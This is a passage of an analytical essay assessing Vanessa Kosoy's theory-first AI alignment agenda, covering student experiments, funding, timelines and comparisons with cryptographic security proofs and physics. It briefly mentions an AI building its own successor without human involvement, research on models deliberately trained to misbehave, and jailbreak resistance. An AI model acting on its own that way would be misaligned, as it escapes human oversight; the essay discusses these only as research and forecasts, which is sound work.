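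If this is right, infra-Bayesianism contributes something the modeller didn't put in. The modeller has to list a hypothesis for each kind of game, but the agent learns which game it is playing. Kosoy conceded that she was describing a standard for algorithms to meet and didn't yet have a practical algorithm for the full range of games. She also noted that an agent could meet the standard by blindly trying one complete policy after another, but that this would miss the point of exploiting regularities in the world.

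The 2026 experiments don't test her answer. The students concentrated on the game that she says a classical learner can also handle, and they told their agent the rules of every game with a predictor. According to *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, one advantage of this decision theory is that an agent learning from its environment can run it as code. The students have shown that such code can run, but not that it learns to play these games. They could test this by choosing games in which classical learners fail, hiding the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and letting both agents play repeatedly.

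Pseudocausality rules out games in which the agent's reward depends on what it would do in a situation that never arises. For example, suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega puts $100 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw it full. An agent that would do so should get the $100, but Murphy can choose a world in which Omega expects this agent to take both and leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction. It therefore expects the box to be empty, takes both for a guaranteed $1, and may also take both if it does see the second box full.

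A little noise solves this, at least over many rounds. Suppose Omega fills the box by mistake 1% of the time. A world with the wrong prediction then has a 1% chance of producing a contradiction in each round. This barely matters in one round, but the chance of avoiding a contradiction falls to about 37% after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. Murphy can no longer keep using that world, and the agent's guaranteed average approaches the best possible.

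Kosoy leaned towards the view that we shouldn't expect an agent to succeed without the noise. A learner that sees something its hypothesis rules out has to abandon the hypothesis, so it can't stick to the plan based on it. The commenter expected more from a learning agent, and Kosoy answered that there was probably an impossibility theorem to be found. Since no real predictor is perfect, this exception matters little to the framework in practice.

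### What these experiments can test

These experiments show that programmers can turn the definitions into a working agent, and that the agent can be far too cautious. They are all toy tests, so they provide no evidence about trained neural networks or alignment protocols.

In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy says that before trusting that her AI was aligned, she would want a detailed mathematical theory, along with computational experiments and knowledge from other sciences that validate the theory's modelling assumptions. The students' experiments can't validate those assumptions, because the students built worlds that fit them. In the bandit with two ranges, for instance, the true chances always stayed within the ranges the students gave the agent.

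This also made the comparison with Bayesian agents uneven. The framework is meant for agents whose hypotheses leave out part of the truth, but only the Bayesian agents had seriously wrong beliefs. A fairer test would give both agents slightly wrong information, perhaps by letting the second arm's chance sometimes fall to 0.2, below the minimum of 0.4 that the infra-Bayesian agent expects.

The program also handles only a finite number of outcomes, a small number of hypotheses, and decisions that don't affect what happens next. The students say that extending it to continuous states, large sets of hypotheses and neural networks is an open problem. One commenter on the agenda expects a version that could compete with modern language models to look quite different. In their view, it would probably be a partly justified change to how developers fine-tune those models, meant to make them generalise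 more cautiously. Such a change might be useful, but it would be hard to say how much of the original theory still applied.

CORAL does not appear to have commented publicly on the work, and no independent replication or critique seems to have followed. The students say they have already begun some of the follow-up work, and their priority is multi-step decisions. Kosoy had told Petillo that she hadn't yet got around to creating an experimental group. That is a weaker excuse for the lack of experiments now that part-time students have built an agent, though a small one, during a programme of three-month projects.

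## Who has funded the work, and how a funder could value it

CORAL tried to hire a third researcher but failed to raise the money. On Manifund, a website where donors can back charitable projects, Kosoy asked for about a year's salary, overheads and conference travel. The proposal is undated, but in March 2026 the site listed it as not funded, with nothing raised and no comments. Kosoy wrote that the new researcher would train with the group and help write papers, and she didn't mention experiments.

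This failure is weak evidence against the agenda. Nobody left a reason, and donors may have missed the page or assumed that someone else would pay. CORAL already had backers and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. Kosoy named five sources: MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, a British government body that funds speculative research), and a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a random draw picks one of them to decide where the whole pot goes, so the lottery money may reflect one person's judgement. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy herself rather than the group.

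### What the funders gave, and why

The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report contains the oldest and fullest explanation of a grant to Kosoy. In it, Oliver Habryka explained why the fund had given her $100,000, the largest grant of its regular round. He hadn't had the chance to understand her agenda fully, so he relied mainly on references. Researchers at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, along with a few independent ones, strongly recommended her. Almost all of them thought her direction was worth pursuing, though they didn't all think it was the most promising in the field. Habryka also admired her critiques of other people's research. He was more excited about this grant than any other in the round, partly because he had had great difficulty finding researchers in the field who excited him.

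These are reasonable grounds for a grant of this size, but they are stronger evidence about Kosoy than about her theory. MIRI was already paying her, so its researchers weren't neutral referees.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $140,000 for CORAL, including $50,000 awarded before the round had finished. Evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar given to an applicant would do, and an algorithm turns their estimates into recommended grants. The fund doesn't publish reasons for individual grants.

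CORAL's share was about 0.4% of the $34.33 million recommended in that round. John Wentworth got $258,000 for his research. Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to neural networks, got $276,000, but $206,000 of that depended on matching donations from others. Timaeus works much more closely with experiments than CORAL does, yet it could count on only half as much money. So there is no sign that the evaluators penalised CORAL for its lack of tests. CORAL's grant isn't evidence of broad enthusiasm either, because the process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

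The same 2023 announcement includes $339,900 from a related programme, Lightspeed Grants, for general support of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a nonprofit that has hosted some of Kosoy's work. The announcement doesn't give Kosoy's share. Gavin, who compiled a list of alignment projects that year, named Lightspeed as one of the agenda's funders and estimated that two people worked on it full time. He also warned that his list probably contained more than ten errors.

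ARIA funded the work for a more specific purpose. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme has 22 projects in its theory area, including Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", run through ALTER. ARIA doesn't say how much that project received. It asked the teams to design languages in which people, and later AI systems, could describe part of the world and state what a safe controller must do there. A computer could then check a proof that the controller met those requirements. ARIA expected the teams to produce one document, roughly the length of a dissertation, defining the languages. It wanted experts on several ways of representing uncertainty, including imprecise probability, the field from which Kosoy and Appel took credal sets. A funder can therefore find some of this mathematics useful without believing that it will ever justify COSI.

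### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, did the most thorough review of similar research in 2016, two years before Kosoy set out her agenda. It considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, and gave it $500,000 instead. MIRI had submitted five recent results from its mathematical research on agents, including an unfinished 2015 draft by Kosoy on how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check.

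Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed the papers with eight outside academics. One Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. The reviewers generally thought the work was neither trivial nor impressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together amounted to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews.

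MIRI had predicted that the reviewers wouldn't be impressed, and that this would probably happen whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the review was weak evidence about its progress. But one reviewer found a paper technically impressive, so the reviewers could recognise good work at least some of the time.

The review may also have come too early for some of the results. The fifth, logical induction, was so new that no outside academic saw it. It uses a market, and Appel and Kosoy's proof nine years later uses a very similar one.

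The advisers' view of the research's likely usefulness matters more for Kosoy's agenda. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). They didn't object to the lack of experiments as such, but they had an intuition, which Open Philanthropy shared, that safety research would do best in close contact with the most advanced AI.

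Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI some money, partly because it distrusted its own assessment. Few people were qualified to judge the work. Open Philanthropy also thought supporting MIRI would bring more researchers and a wider range of ideas into a small field. A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the sum it had first turned down.

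### What the AI Security Institute asks for

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more recently turned some of Kosoy's ideas into questions for other researchers. The questions appear in *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of AISI's Alignment Project. Most are about neural networks, such as why some training settings work better than others and when a model that behaves well in training will stop doing so. AISI starts from the networks that companies already train, whereas Kosoy starts from an ideal agent and hopes someone will eventually connect it with deep learning.

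Even so, AISI cites Kosoy several times and recommends reading about infra-Bayesianism. It asks for a prior that favours simple hypotheses but lets an agent plan in polynomial time, so that proofs could apply to systems that run on real hardware. It also asks for an algorithm whose regret stays sublinear even if the world contains traps and isn't among the agent's hypotheses. Traps make this impossible in general, so a solution would need a further assumption, such as access to a reliable advisor. AISI suggests password-guessing games as a test.

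Another of AISI's questions is whether Kosoy's theory of ambiguous online learning, which covers problems where more than one answer can be right, extends to deep networks. Learning theorists use the Littlestone dimension to measure how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn when an adversary chooses the examples, and Kosoy has a version for ambiguous problems. If her theory does extend, AISI asks whether her version predicts resistance to jailbreaks, or behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, better than the original does. Researchers could test this on models, and her version could fail the test. AISI also proposes using part of infra-Bayesian theory to detect when two parts of a network begin to treat each other as agents with private goals. Researchers could then try to prevent this in models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

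AISI is only suggesting these projects, and perhaps nobody will take them up. But it often pairs a theoretical question with an experiment from the start, whereas Kosoy's plan leaves most experiments until the theory can support a protocol. Someone outside CORAL could start on AISI's suggested projects now.

### How much time is left

MIRI funded Kosoy's research before most other funders did, then shifted towards outreach and policy. She told Petillo that it shifted because its people had come to believe dangerous AI would arrive too soon for anyone to finish the theory, not because they doubted the mathematics. MIRI apparently kept funding her after the change, since she lists it among the previous year's funders in the Manifund proposal.

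In an interview, Kosoy forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was multiple decades away, a much longer timeline than MIRI's, and called it "a little extreme" to expect AGI within ten years. The interview seems to predate her 2024 thesis, so she may have changed her mind since.

Some forecasters still give dates like hers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) in 2047. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI could be dangerous long before it could do all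 that. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Others expect much less time. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, or grows six- to eightfold in a year. Kosoy's warning that a trend may not continue also applies to this one.

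Suppose the theory is ready in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures give a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) that AGI arrives by then, which would leave a 60% chance that the theory is ready first. Someone who agrees with Clark might put the chance of the theory being ready first at 2%. The Metaculus date falls within the 20 years in which Open Philanthropy's advisers thought this kind of research was least likely to help, while the institute's date falls well outside them.

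ARIA, one of CORAL's funders, has already changed its plans because AI advanced faster than it had projected. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme had meant to develop specialised AI systems that came with safety guarantees. In May 2026, ARIA published a new plan to build tools that let large numbers of ordinary AI agents write software and prove it correct, and to try them first on cybersecurity. It still wants mathematics, but wants people to be able to use it soon. ARIA left the contracts in the area that includes Kosoy's project unchanged.

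### An illustrative estimate

A funder could estimate the chance that the agenda succeeds by splitting it into four parts. Someone has to complete the theory. They have to do so before dangerous AI arrives. The theory has to apply to the systems that companies actually build, and the companies have to adopt it, even if a rival design is cheaper. Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so we can multiply them:

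chance of success = completed × in time × applies × adopted.

The figures below are invented, except for the upper value for "in time", which comes from the 60% above. With the middle values, the chance of success is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5%, or 1 in 200. The last two columns show what happens when one factor changes and the others keep their middle values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Success at the low value | Success at the high value |
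|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 10% | 25% | 50% | 0.20% | 1.00% |
| In time | 2% | 20% | 60% | 0.05% | 1.50% |
| Applies | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.13% | 1.25% |
| Adopted | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0.25% | 0.75% |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, but we are more unsure about some factors than others. Uncertainty about time changes the result thirtyfold, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 67, while uncertainty about applicability changes it tenfold. Two funders who agree about the quality of Kosoy's mathematics could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive.

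In the Manifund proposal, Kosoy gave three likely causes of failure: not finding a suitable researcher, hiring someone who wasn't skilled enough, and choosing a research direction that didn't work. Those are sensible risks to list for a one-year post, but a funder also has to consider that AI may arrive before the theory is ready, or that the theory may not fit it.

One of CORAL's current topics is compositional learning theory, which is meant to explain how a learner can exploit the fact that the world's patterns are built from simpler parts. Kosoy thinks it may explain why deep learning works, or lead to algorithms that can compete with it. Either result would make the agenda's wider theory much more likely to fit real systems. Work on traps and self-reference may matter as much in the end, but would raise that chance less.

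Multiplying average values can also mislead, because the second and third factors are linked. If dangerous AI comes soon, it will probably come from deep learning as companies practise it today, which the theory doesn't yet describe. Suppose the early and late cases are equally likely. In the early case, the theory is never ready in time and would have had only a 10% chance of applying. In the late case, it has a 40% chance of being ready and a 30% chance of applying. Both factors then average 20%, as in the table, and multiplying the averages gives 4%. But the theory can succeed only in the late case, so the correct figure is half of 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. This raises the overall chance of success from 0.5% to 0.75%. A funder should therefore estimate the theory's chance of applying from only the cases where it is finished in time.

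### What one more researcher would buy

A donor to CORAL would be funding only part of the programme. If $400,000 covers a year for a group of two, a third researcher might cost about $200,000. The group would then do three person-years of work that year instead of two. If the new researcher were as productive as the others, the theory would be ready six months earlier.

Those six months matter only if dangerous AI would have arrived during them. Suppose the chance of that is 1.5%. Multiplying it by the middle values for the other three factors gives 0.015 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 1 in 2,700. A funder who is nearly certain that AI will arrive long before the theory might put that chance at 0.1%, which would lower the result to 1 in 40,000.

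If success would remove a 10% risk of extinction for 8 billion people, spending $200,000 for even a 1 in 40,000 chance of success would save 20,000 lives on average, at $10 each. But similar arithmetic makes almost any alignment project look good if someone believes it has a tiny chance of working. The stakes are the same for every project in the field, so they can't help a funder choose between them. A funder would do better to ask whether $200,000 would do more at CORAL than at the best alternative, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators to estimate.

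The calculation also gives no value to an unfinished theory. That is too pessimistic, because someone may use a partial result for another purpose, as ARIA and AISI hope to do. A grant may also train a researcher who later moves to more useful work. These benefits are smaller than preventing a catastrophe, but they are more likely and don't depend on finishing the theory before anyone builds dangerous AI.

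### AI that writes mathematics

AI may also shorten the time the theory takes. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said results without such proofs could contain errors. The release is too recent for outside mathematicians to have checked much of it.

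A checked proof can still use the wrong definitions, and finding the right ones is a large part of Kosoy's work. For example, nobody had found a definition of regret under which physicalist agents could learn, so there was no theorem for a machine to prove.

Suppose the theory would take 24 years without help, and AI only makes the proofs ten times faster. If proofs take up half of the time, the total falls to about 13 years, and if they take up a quarter, it falls to about 19. Either speedup would make a big difference to someone who expects AGI in 2050, but neither would be enough for someone who expects it in 2032.

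AI could also help with definitions, because theorists often test a definition by looking for a counterexample, as Matolcsi and Kosoy did with the hot stove. A model that found counterexamples within minutes would keep Kosoy from building on bad definitions. She would still have to decide what to try next, and whether the surviving definitions apply to real agents.

The same kind of AI may speed up the development of more powerful AI. If it halves both the time needed for the theory and the time until dangerous AI arrives, their order stays the same. The theory benefits only if AI speeds up mathematics more than it speeds up AI development. That is possible, since theorists don't have to wait for new chips or long training runs. But AI developers can quickly measure whether a change has made a model more capable, and nobody has such a simple measure of whether a theory of agents is improving.

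This weakens the case for funding a third salary if computing time and access to an AI model that is good at mathematics would achieve more. It also makes experiments cheaper. ARIA says AI agents can now write software far faster than human engineers, so CORAL could probably run a toy test of IUCB, the learning algorithm from Kosoy's thesis, without hiring anyone.

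## The comparison with cryptography

Kosoy compares her agenda with cryptography, but she doesn't predict that alignment will develop as cryptography did. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she writes that a mathematical theory would let researchers prove that an AI design is aligned, or at least form "strongly supported conjectures", as cryptographers do. She made the same point to Petillo. She also warns that an alignment proof would be useless if its assumptions failed in the real machine, just as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

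Others have drawn similar comparisons. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes MIRI's view that designing an AI smarter than people is hard in much the same way as designing a cipher to withstand an intelligent adversary. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another part of the institute's research agenda, argues that high-assurance alignment will need formal guarantees as well as observations.

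Cryptography is an attractive model because a proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which a tester can't try.

### From Shannon to proofs by reduction

In the 1940s, Claude Shannon proved that no amount of computing power can break a cipher called the one-time pad. The sender and receiver share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. Suppose a general sends 1 for "attack" and 0 for "retreat". An eavesdropper who intercepts a 1 learns nothing, because the key was equally likely to have flipped the bit or left it alone. But the general can use the key only once. Shannon also proved that any perfectly secret cipher needs a key at least as long as the message, so most practical ciphers offer weaker security.

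In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali precisely defined a weaker form of security. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, picked at random, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing time can do noticeably better than chance. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message. If the same message always produced the same result, the attacker could encrypt both messages and compare, so a secure scheme must use randomness. The plain form of RSA, the best-known public-key method, uses none and so doesn't meet the definition.

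Nobody has proved outright that a practical public-key scheme meets such a definition. Modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but nobody knows for certain that any exist. Quanta Magazine (2022) reports a proof by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that the existence of one-way functions depends on how hard it is to tell random strings from strings that contain some information. Because they lack outright proofs of security, cryptographers use proofs by reduction, which show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a well-studied problem that is widely believed to be hard.

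### A reduction, step by step

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. In 1993, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway analysed a signature scheme that *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) calls arguably the simplest of all. It uses a function f that anyone can compute but only the signer can reverse. The signer computes a hash of the message m, which is a scrambled number h(m) that anyone can compute from the message. The signature is the number s for which f(s) = h(m), so anyone can check it by computing both sides.

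A signature scheme is secure if no feasible forger, after requesting signatures on any messages they like, has more than a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message.

The first assumption is that, without the secret, nobody can feasibly find the input that gives a randomly chosen output y of f. The second is that the hash function behaves as if each of its values were chosen at random, so the forger can learn a hash value only by querying the function.

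**Proof.** Suppose a successful forger exists. We can use it to reverse f on a given y by answering its requests for hash values and signatures ourselves. The forger asks for Q hash values. We pick one of these requests at random and answer it with y. For every other message, we choose a random number x and answer f(x). The forger can't tell these answers from real hash values. If it asks for a signature on one of those other messages, we give it x, which is a valid signature, so we don't need to know the secret. If it forges a signature on the message whose hash was y, that signature is a number that f maps to y. We pick the right message one time in Q, and otherwise we start again.

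If the forger asks for 1,000 hash values, takes an hour and always succeeds, we can reverse f in about 1,000 hours. So if reversing f takes at least a million hours, this guarantees that a forger who asks for 1,000 hash values and always succeeds needs at least about 1,000 hours.

This guarantee covers every method of forgery that treats the hash function as random, including methods no one has thought of. A similar guarantee for AI systems would be very useful, since developers can't list in advance every way a system more capable than they are might go wrong.

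### What a loose reduction leaves

The factor of Q can greatly weaken the guarantee. Cryptographers say that a scheme has 128-bit security if breaking it takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose reversing f takes that many steps. A forger can compute hash values on their own computers, so Q might be 2⁶⁰. Dividing 2¹²⁸ by 2⁶⁰ leaves 2⁶⁸, so the proof guarantees only 68-bit security.

Jean-Sébastien Coron later improved the reduction for RSA, so the loss depends on the number of signatures the forger obtains instead of the number of hash values. The table assumes 2³⁰ signatures and an attacker who can carry out 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) steps a second.

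| Reduction | Loss factor | Guaranteed security | Shortest attack the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 1 | 128 bits | 9 trillion years |
| Coron's | 2³⁰ | 98 bits | 8,700 years |
| Bellare and Rogaway's | 2⁶⁰ | 68 bits | 4 minutes |

The real scheme may still take trillions of years to break, but the proof doesn't establish that. To get a 128-bit guarantee from the looser reduction, the designers would need a function that takes 2¹⁸⁸ steps to reverse, which means longer keys and slower signatures. According to Koblitz and Menezes, standards bodies generally don't make this adjustment.

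Some losses are far greater. One celebrated theorem supports a family of ciphers meant to resist quantum computers, and for reasonable settings its loss factor is 2⁵⁰⁴, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless solving the underlying problem takes more than 2⁵⁰⁴ steps. Ignoring a loss can also be a mistake. The designers of the signature scheme MQDSS proved a reduction without working out its loss, and chose settings for 128-bit security from the best known attacks on the underlying problem. In 2019, Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed, without contradicting the theorem, how to forge a signature in 2⁹⁵ operations, about 8.6 billion times fewer than the intended 2¹²⁸.

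The regret bound in Kosoy's thesis is loose in the same way, because even for a very small problem it guarantees nothing for about the first 150 million rounds.

### How security proofs have failed

Koblitz and Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to security and often makes papers misleading. Both are mathematicians who work on cryptography, and they have kept collecting examples of this. Other specialists, including Jonathan Katz, Yehuda Lindell and Oded Goldreich, credit rigorous proofs with turning cryptography from an art into a science.

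Victor Shoup wrote that such proofs essentially rule out all shortcuts, even ones nobody has imagined. Soon afterward, he found a famous error in the security proof for OAEP that had gone unnoticed for seven years. Bellare and Rogaway had introduced OAEP in 1994 as a way to scramble a message with random padding before encrypting it. It became the industry standard for RSA, partly because people believed Bellare and Rogaway had proved it secure even against an attacker who can have any ciphertext decrypted except the one under attack.

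A proof of this kind must show how to answer the attacker's decryption requests without the secret key. Bellare and Rogaway did this by watching which hash values the attacker asked for. But encrypting the target message also uses hash values, and Shoup explains in *OAEP Reconsidered* that an attacker might alter the target ciphertext into a new one that depends on one of those values without ever asking for it. The argument therefore worked only against attackers who make all their decryption requests before they see the target. Shoup also proved that no standard reduction, meaning one that uses the attacker and the function f without relying on how they work internally, could fill this gap.

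RSA with OAEP turned out to be secure anyway, "essentially by accident, rather than by design", because of special algebraic properties of RSA. Shoup showed this for one common setting, and others extended the proof to the rest. But the general proof is so loose that it guarantees little at practical key sizes. Boldyreva adds in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* that the guarantee is even weaker than this suggests, because the proof considers an attacker with only one target ciphertext.

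In 2001, James Manger broke a version of RSA with OAEP in a different way. When a computer rejected a ciphertext, he used its error message or response time to learn about the contents. The definition of security covered only what the computer decrypted, so even a perfect proof would not have ruled out this attack.

TLS, which protects web traffic, has suffered many such attacks. In 2001, Hugo Krawczyk proved that its method of encryption was secure, but his proof left out the padding that real messages contain. Two years later, Brice Canvel and colleagues used the padding to recover parts of messages. Engineers changed the protocol in 2006, and in 2011 other researchers proved the new version secure as long as attackers can't tell why a decryption failed. In 2013, Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson found that attackers could tell from tiny differences in timing.

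A security proof for Bluetooth pairing missed an attack because it simplified what the devices do. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, and they combine the points into a shared secret key. Each device also shows a short number calculated from the points, so the owner can check that nobody has tampered with the points. In 2009, Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this was secure. His proof treated each point as a single object, but real devices calculated the number from only one of each point's two coordinates. In 2018, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could set the other coordinate to zero without changing the number. One time in four, both devices then ended up with a secret key of zero, which the attacker also knew.

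Koblitz and Menezes list ten major flawed proofs in cryptography, and between two and eleven years passed before someone published each flaw. Seven of the proofs had appeared at the field's leading conferences. They blame rushed reviewers, and authors who put the proofs in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper also went through conference review.

Computers can check proofs more carefully, but a checked proof can still describe the wrong system. By 2019, researchers had used handwritten proofs, an automated analysis and a machine-checked proof to study one way of opening a connection in TLS 1.3. Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron still found an attack that deceived a user's computer about who it was talking to.

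### Can the agenda say what alignment means?

A cryptographer can define security as a game with a clear winner. Kosoy can similarly define learning as low regret, but does not yet have a comparable definition of alignment. An agent with low regret is good at pursuing the reward function its designers gave it, but that function may be the wrong one. A definition of alignment also needs a mathematical account of what a person values.

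One difficulty in inferring goals from behaviour, which Kosoy describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, is that any behaviour perfectly pursues the goal of behaving exactly that way. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that inferring someone's goals from their behaviour alone is essentially impossible. Kosoy argues that it can be done. Goldwasser was initially interested in using cryptographic tools for alignment, but had trouble with the usual description of alignment as agreement with human values. "I don't even know what that means," she said, in remarks reproduced in *Slipping past security targets* (2025).

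People used ciphers for centuries before Goldwasser and Micali defined secure encryption, so the lack of a definition doesn't show that the agenda has failed. Kosoy told Petillo that she hopes a theory of agents will eventually provide one. But she has no aligned superhuman AI to compare a definition with, whereas Goldwasser and Micali could compare theirs with existing ciphers and see that it ruled out plain RSA for a good reason.

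Even a good definition may need years of attacks before anyone sees what it leaves out. Koblitz and Menezes (2011), in *Another Look at Security Definitions*, found surprising uncertainty about the right definitions for tools as basic as signatures. The usual definition requires that Bob be unable to forge Alice's signature. But with some schemes that meet it, Bob can create a key of his own that makes Alice's signature on a winning online lottery ticket look like his, and then claim her prize.

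### Who attacks the assumptions?

Cryptographers trust RSA mainly because many people have tried for decades to factor large numbers efficiently, and nobody has succeeded with an ordinary computer. Anyone can understand the problem and check a solution, and a solver would become famous. Assumptions invented for a single scheme attract much less scrutiny. One encryption scheme relied on a new problem about systems of equations, and its designers claimed at least 80-bit security for two settings. Martin Albrecht and colleagues recovered the secret keys in 5 minutes for one setting and 30 minutes for the other.

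Goldwasser and Yael Kalai have warned that cryptographers could end up assuming that the scheme itself is secure. An alignment proof could go wrong in the same way if it assumes that training has produced an agent that wants what its users want, because that is most of what it was supposed to prove.

Outsiders can try to refute the agenda's mathematical conjectures, and ALTER has offered a prize to encourage work on the agenda. But a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says there are still more problems ready to work on than competent researchers. A conjecture that has survived because few people have examined it lacks the strong support that cryptographers' conjectures have.

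Kosoy also needs learning to be feasible, whereas cryptographers need certain problems to be hard. Good encryption looks random to anyone without the key, although a short program that includes the key could produce it. A learner that could quickly discover every such program would break the encryption. So if modern ciphers are secure, her agents can't quickly learn everything that has a short description. Decades of failed attempts to solve a problem would support a claim that it is hard, but similar failures to build an efficient learner would count against a claim that one exists, and the best evidence for that claim would be a learner that works.

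Other assumptions, such as those about how quickly an AI can learn a person's values, are empirical, so outsiders would have to run experiments to challenge them.

### Learning from failure

Engineers could repair TLS after each attack because the damage was limited. With an aligned AI powerful enough to defend humanity, researchers might not get a second attempt. No amount of funding would remove this difference for the final system, though researchers can still test earlier versions against attacks that would do little damage.

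Some of these attacks need only a precise description. In 2015, someone discovered that the lottery trick worked against a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. The trick would have let an attacker obtain a certificate for any site. The designers fixed the protocol before anyone used it. Matolcsi's torture example was a similar attack on infra-Bayesian physicalism, and Kosoy later repaired the theory. She could invite more such attacks by defining COSI precisely enough that hostile readers could look for a case where it meets the definition and still does something terrible.

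*A perspective on AI safety* suggests a way to combine proofs with experiments when the assumptions are about the world. Researchers would state fairly stable observations about large models, such as scaling laws, as explicit assumptions. They would then specify the threat, derive an algorithm with a guarantee, and have red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) look for places where the assumptions fail. CORAL could try something similar with small agents by having a red team build simulated worlds that none of the agent's models describes exactly.

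The best reply to Koblitz and Menezes is that proofs make mistakes easier to locate. After the attack on Bluetooth, researchers could see exactly where Lindell's version of the protocol differed from the real one. Doing this with a long informal argument that an AI is safe would be much harder. Koblitz and Menezes accept much of this. They say proofs force designers to be precise, an obstacle in a proof may reveal a weakness, and ruling out some attacks lets testers concentrate on others.

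That is a good argument for doing the mathematics, and it fits Kosoy's own warning about birthdays. But it holds only if testers can then concentrate on the remaining attacks. Cryptography has had such testers throughout the history of provable security, and they found many of the worst errors by trying to break schemes that the designers had already proved secure.

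## The comparison with theoretical physics

Physicists have sometimes waited decades for a decisive experiment, and both sides of the dispute over theory-first alignment cite this history. Defenders point to theories that physicists worked out long before anyone could use or test them, while critics point to string theory, which has gone decades without a decisive experimental test.

MIRI made the best-known comparison in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but hasn't discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso thinks a pilot could reach the Moon by aiming at it and steering along the way. Beth, a mathematician, thinks nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in space. She is trying to work out how fast a cannon must fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever.

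Newton's laws give the answer in a few lines. A ball fired horizontally falls 4.9 metres in the first second. The Earth's surface drops away by the same amount over a distance of √(2 × 6,371,000 × 4.9), or about 7,900 metres. So a ball travelling at 7.9 kilometres a second falls as fast as the ground curves away, and never lands. Nobody would launch a real rocket from such a cannon, but planning a trip to the Moon requires being able to solve this problem.

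MIRI uses the story to explain why its mathematics looks so remote from real AI. Beth is trying to raise the chance of success above about zero, not from 99% to 100%. She also wants problems precise enough that one person can claim a design does something and another can show that it doesn't. An earlier essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, compares reaching the Moon to building a computer that reliably pursues some simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible.

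This explains the method well, but it isn't evidence that the method will work for AI. Readers know that Beth is on the right track because they have heard of Newton. Beth doesn't know this, and she admits it is hard to tell in advance which questions matter.

Newton could also check his theory against the Moon's orbit. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should fall 1/3,600 as far in a second as a ball does here, or about 1.4 millimetres. Its orbit does bend towards the Earth by about that much, as Newton could work out from measurements astronomers already had, more than 250 years before anyone sent a rocket there. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that Newton's mechanics still wasn't enough to get a rocket to the Moon. Engineers had to solve many other problems, and many of those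 were at least as hard as the theory.

### Three predictions that had to wait

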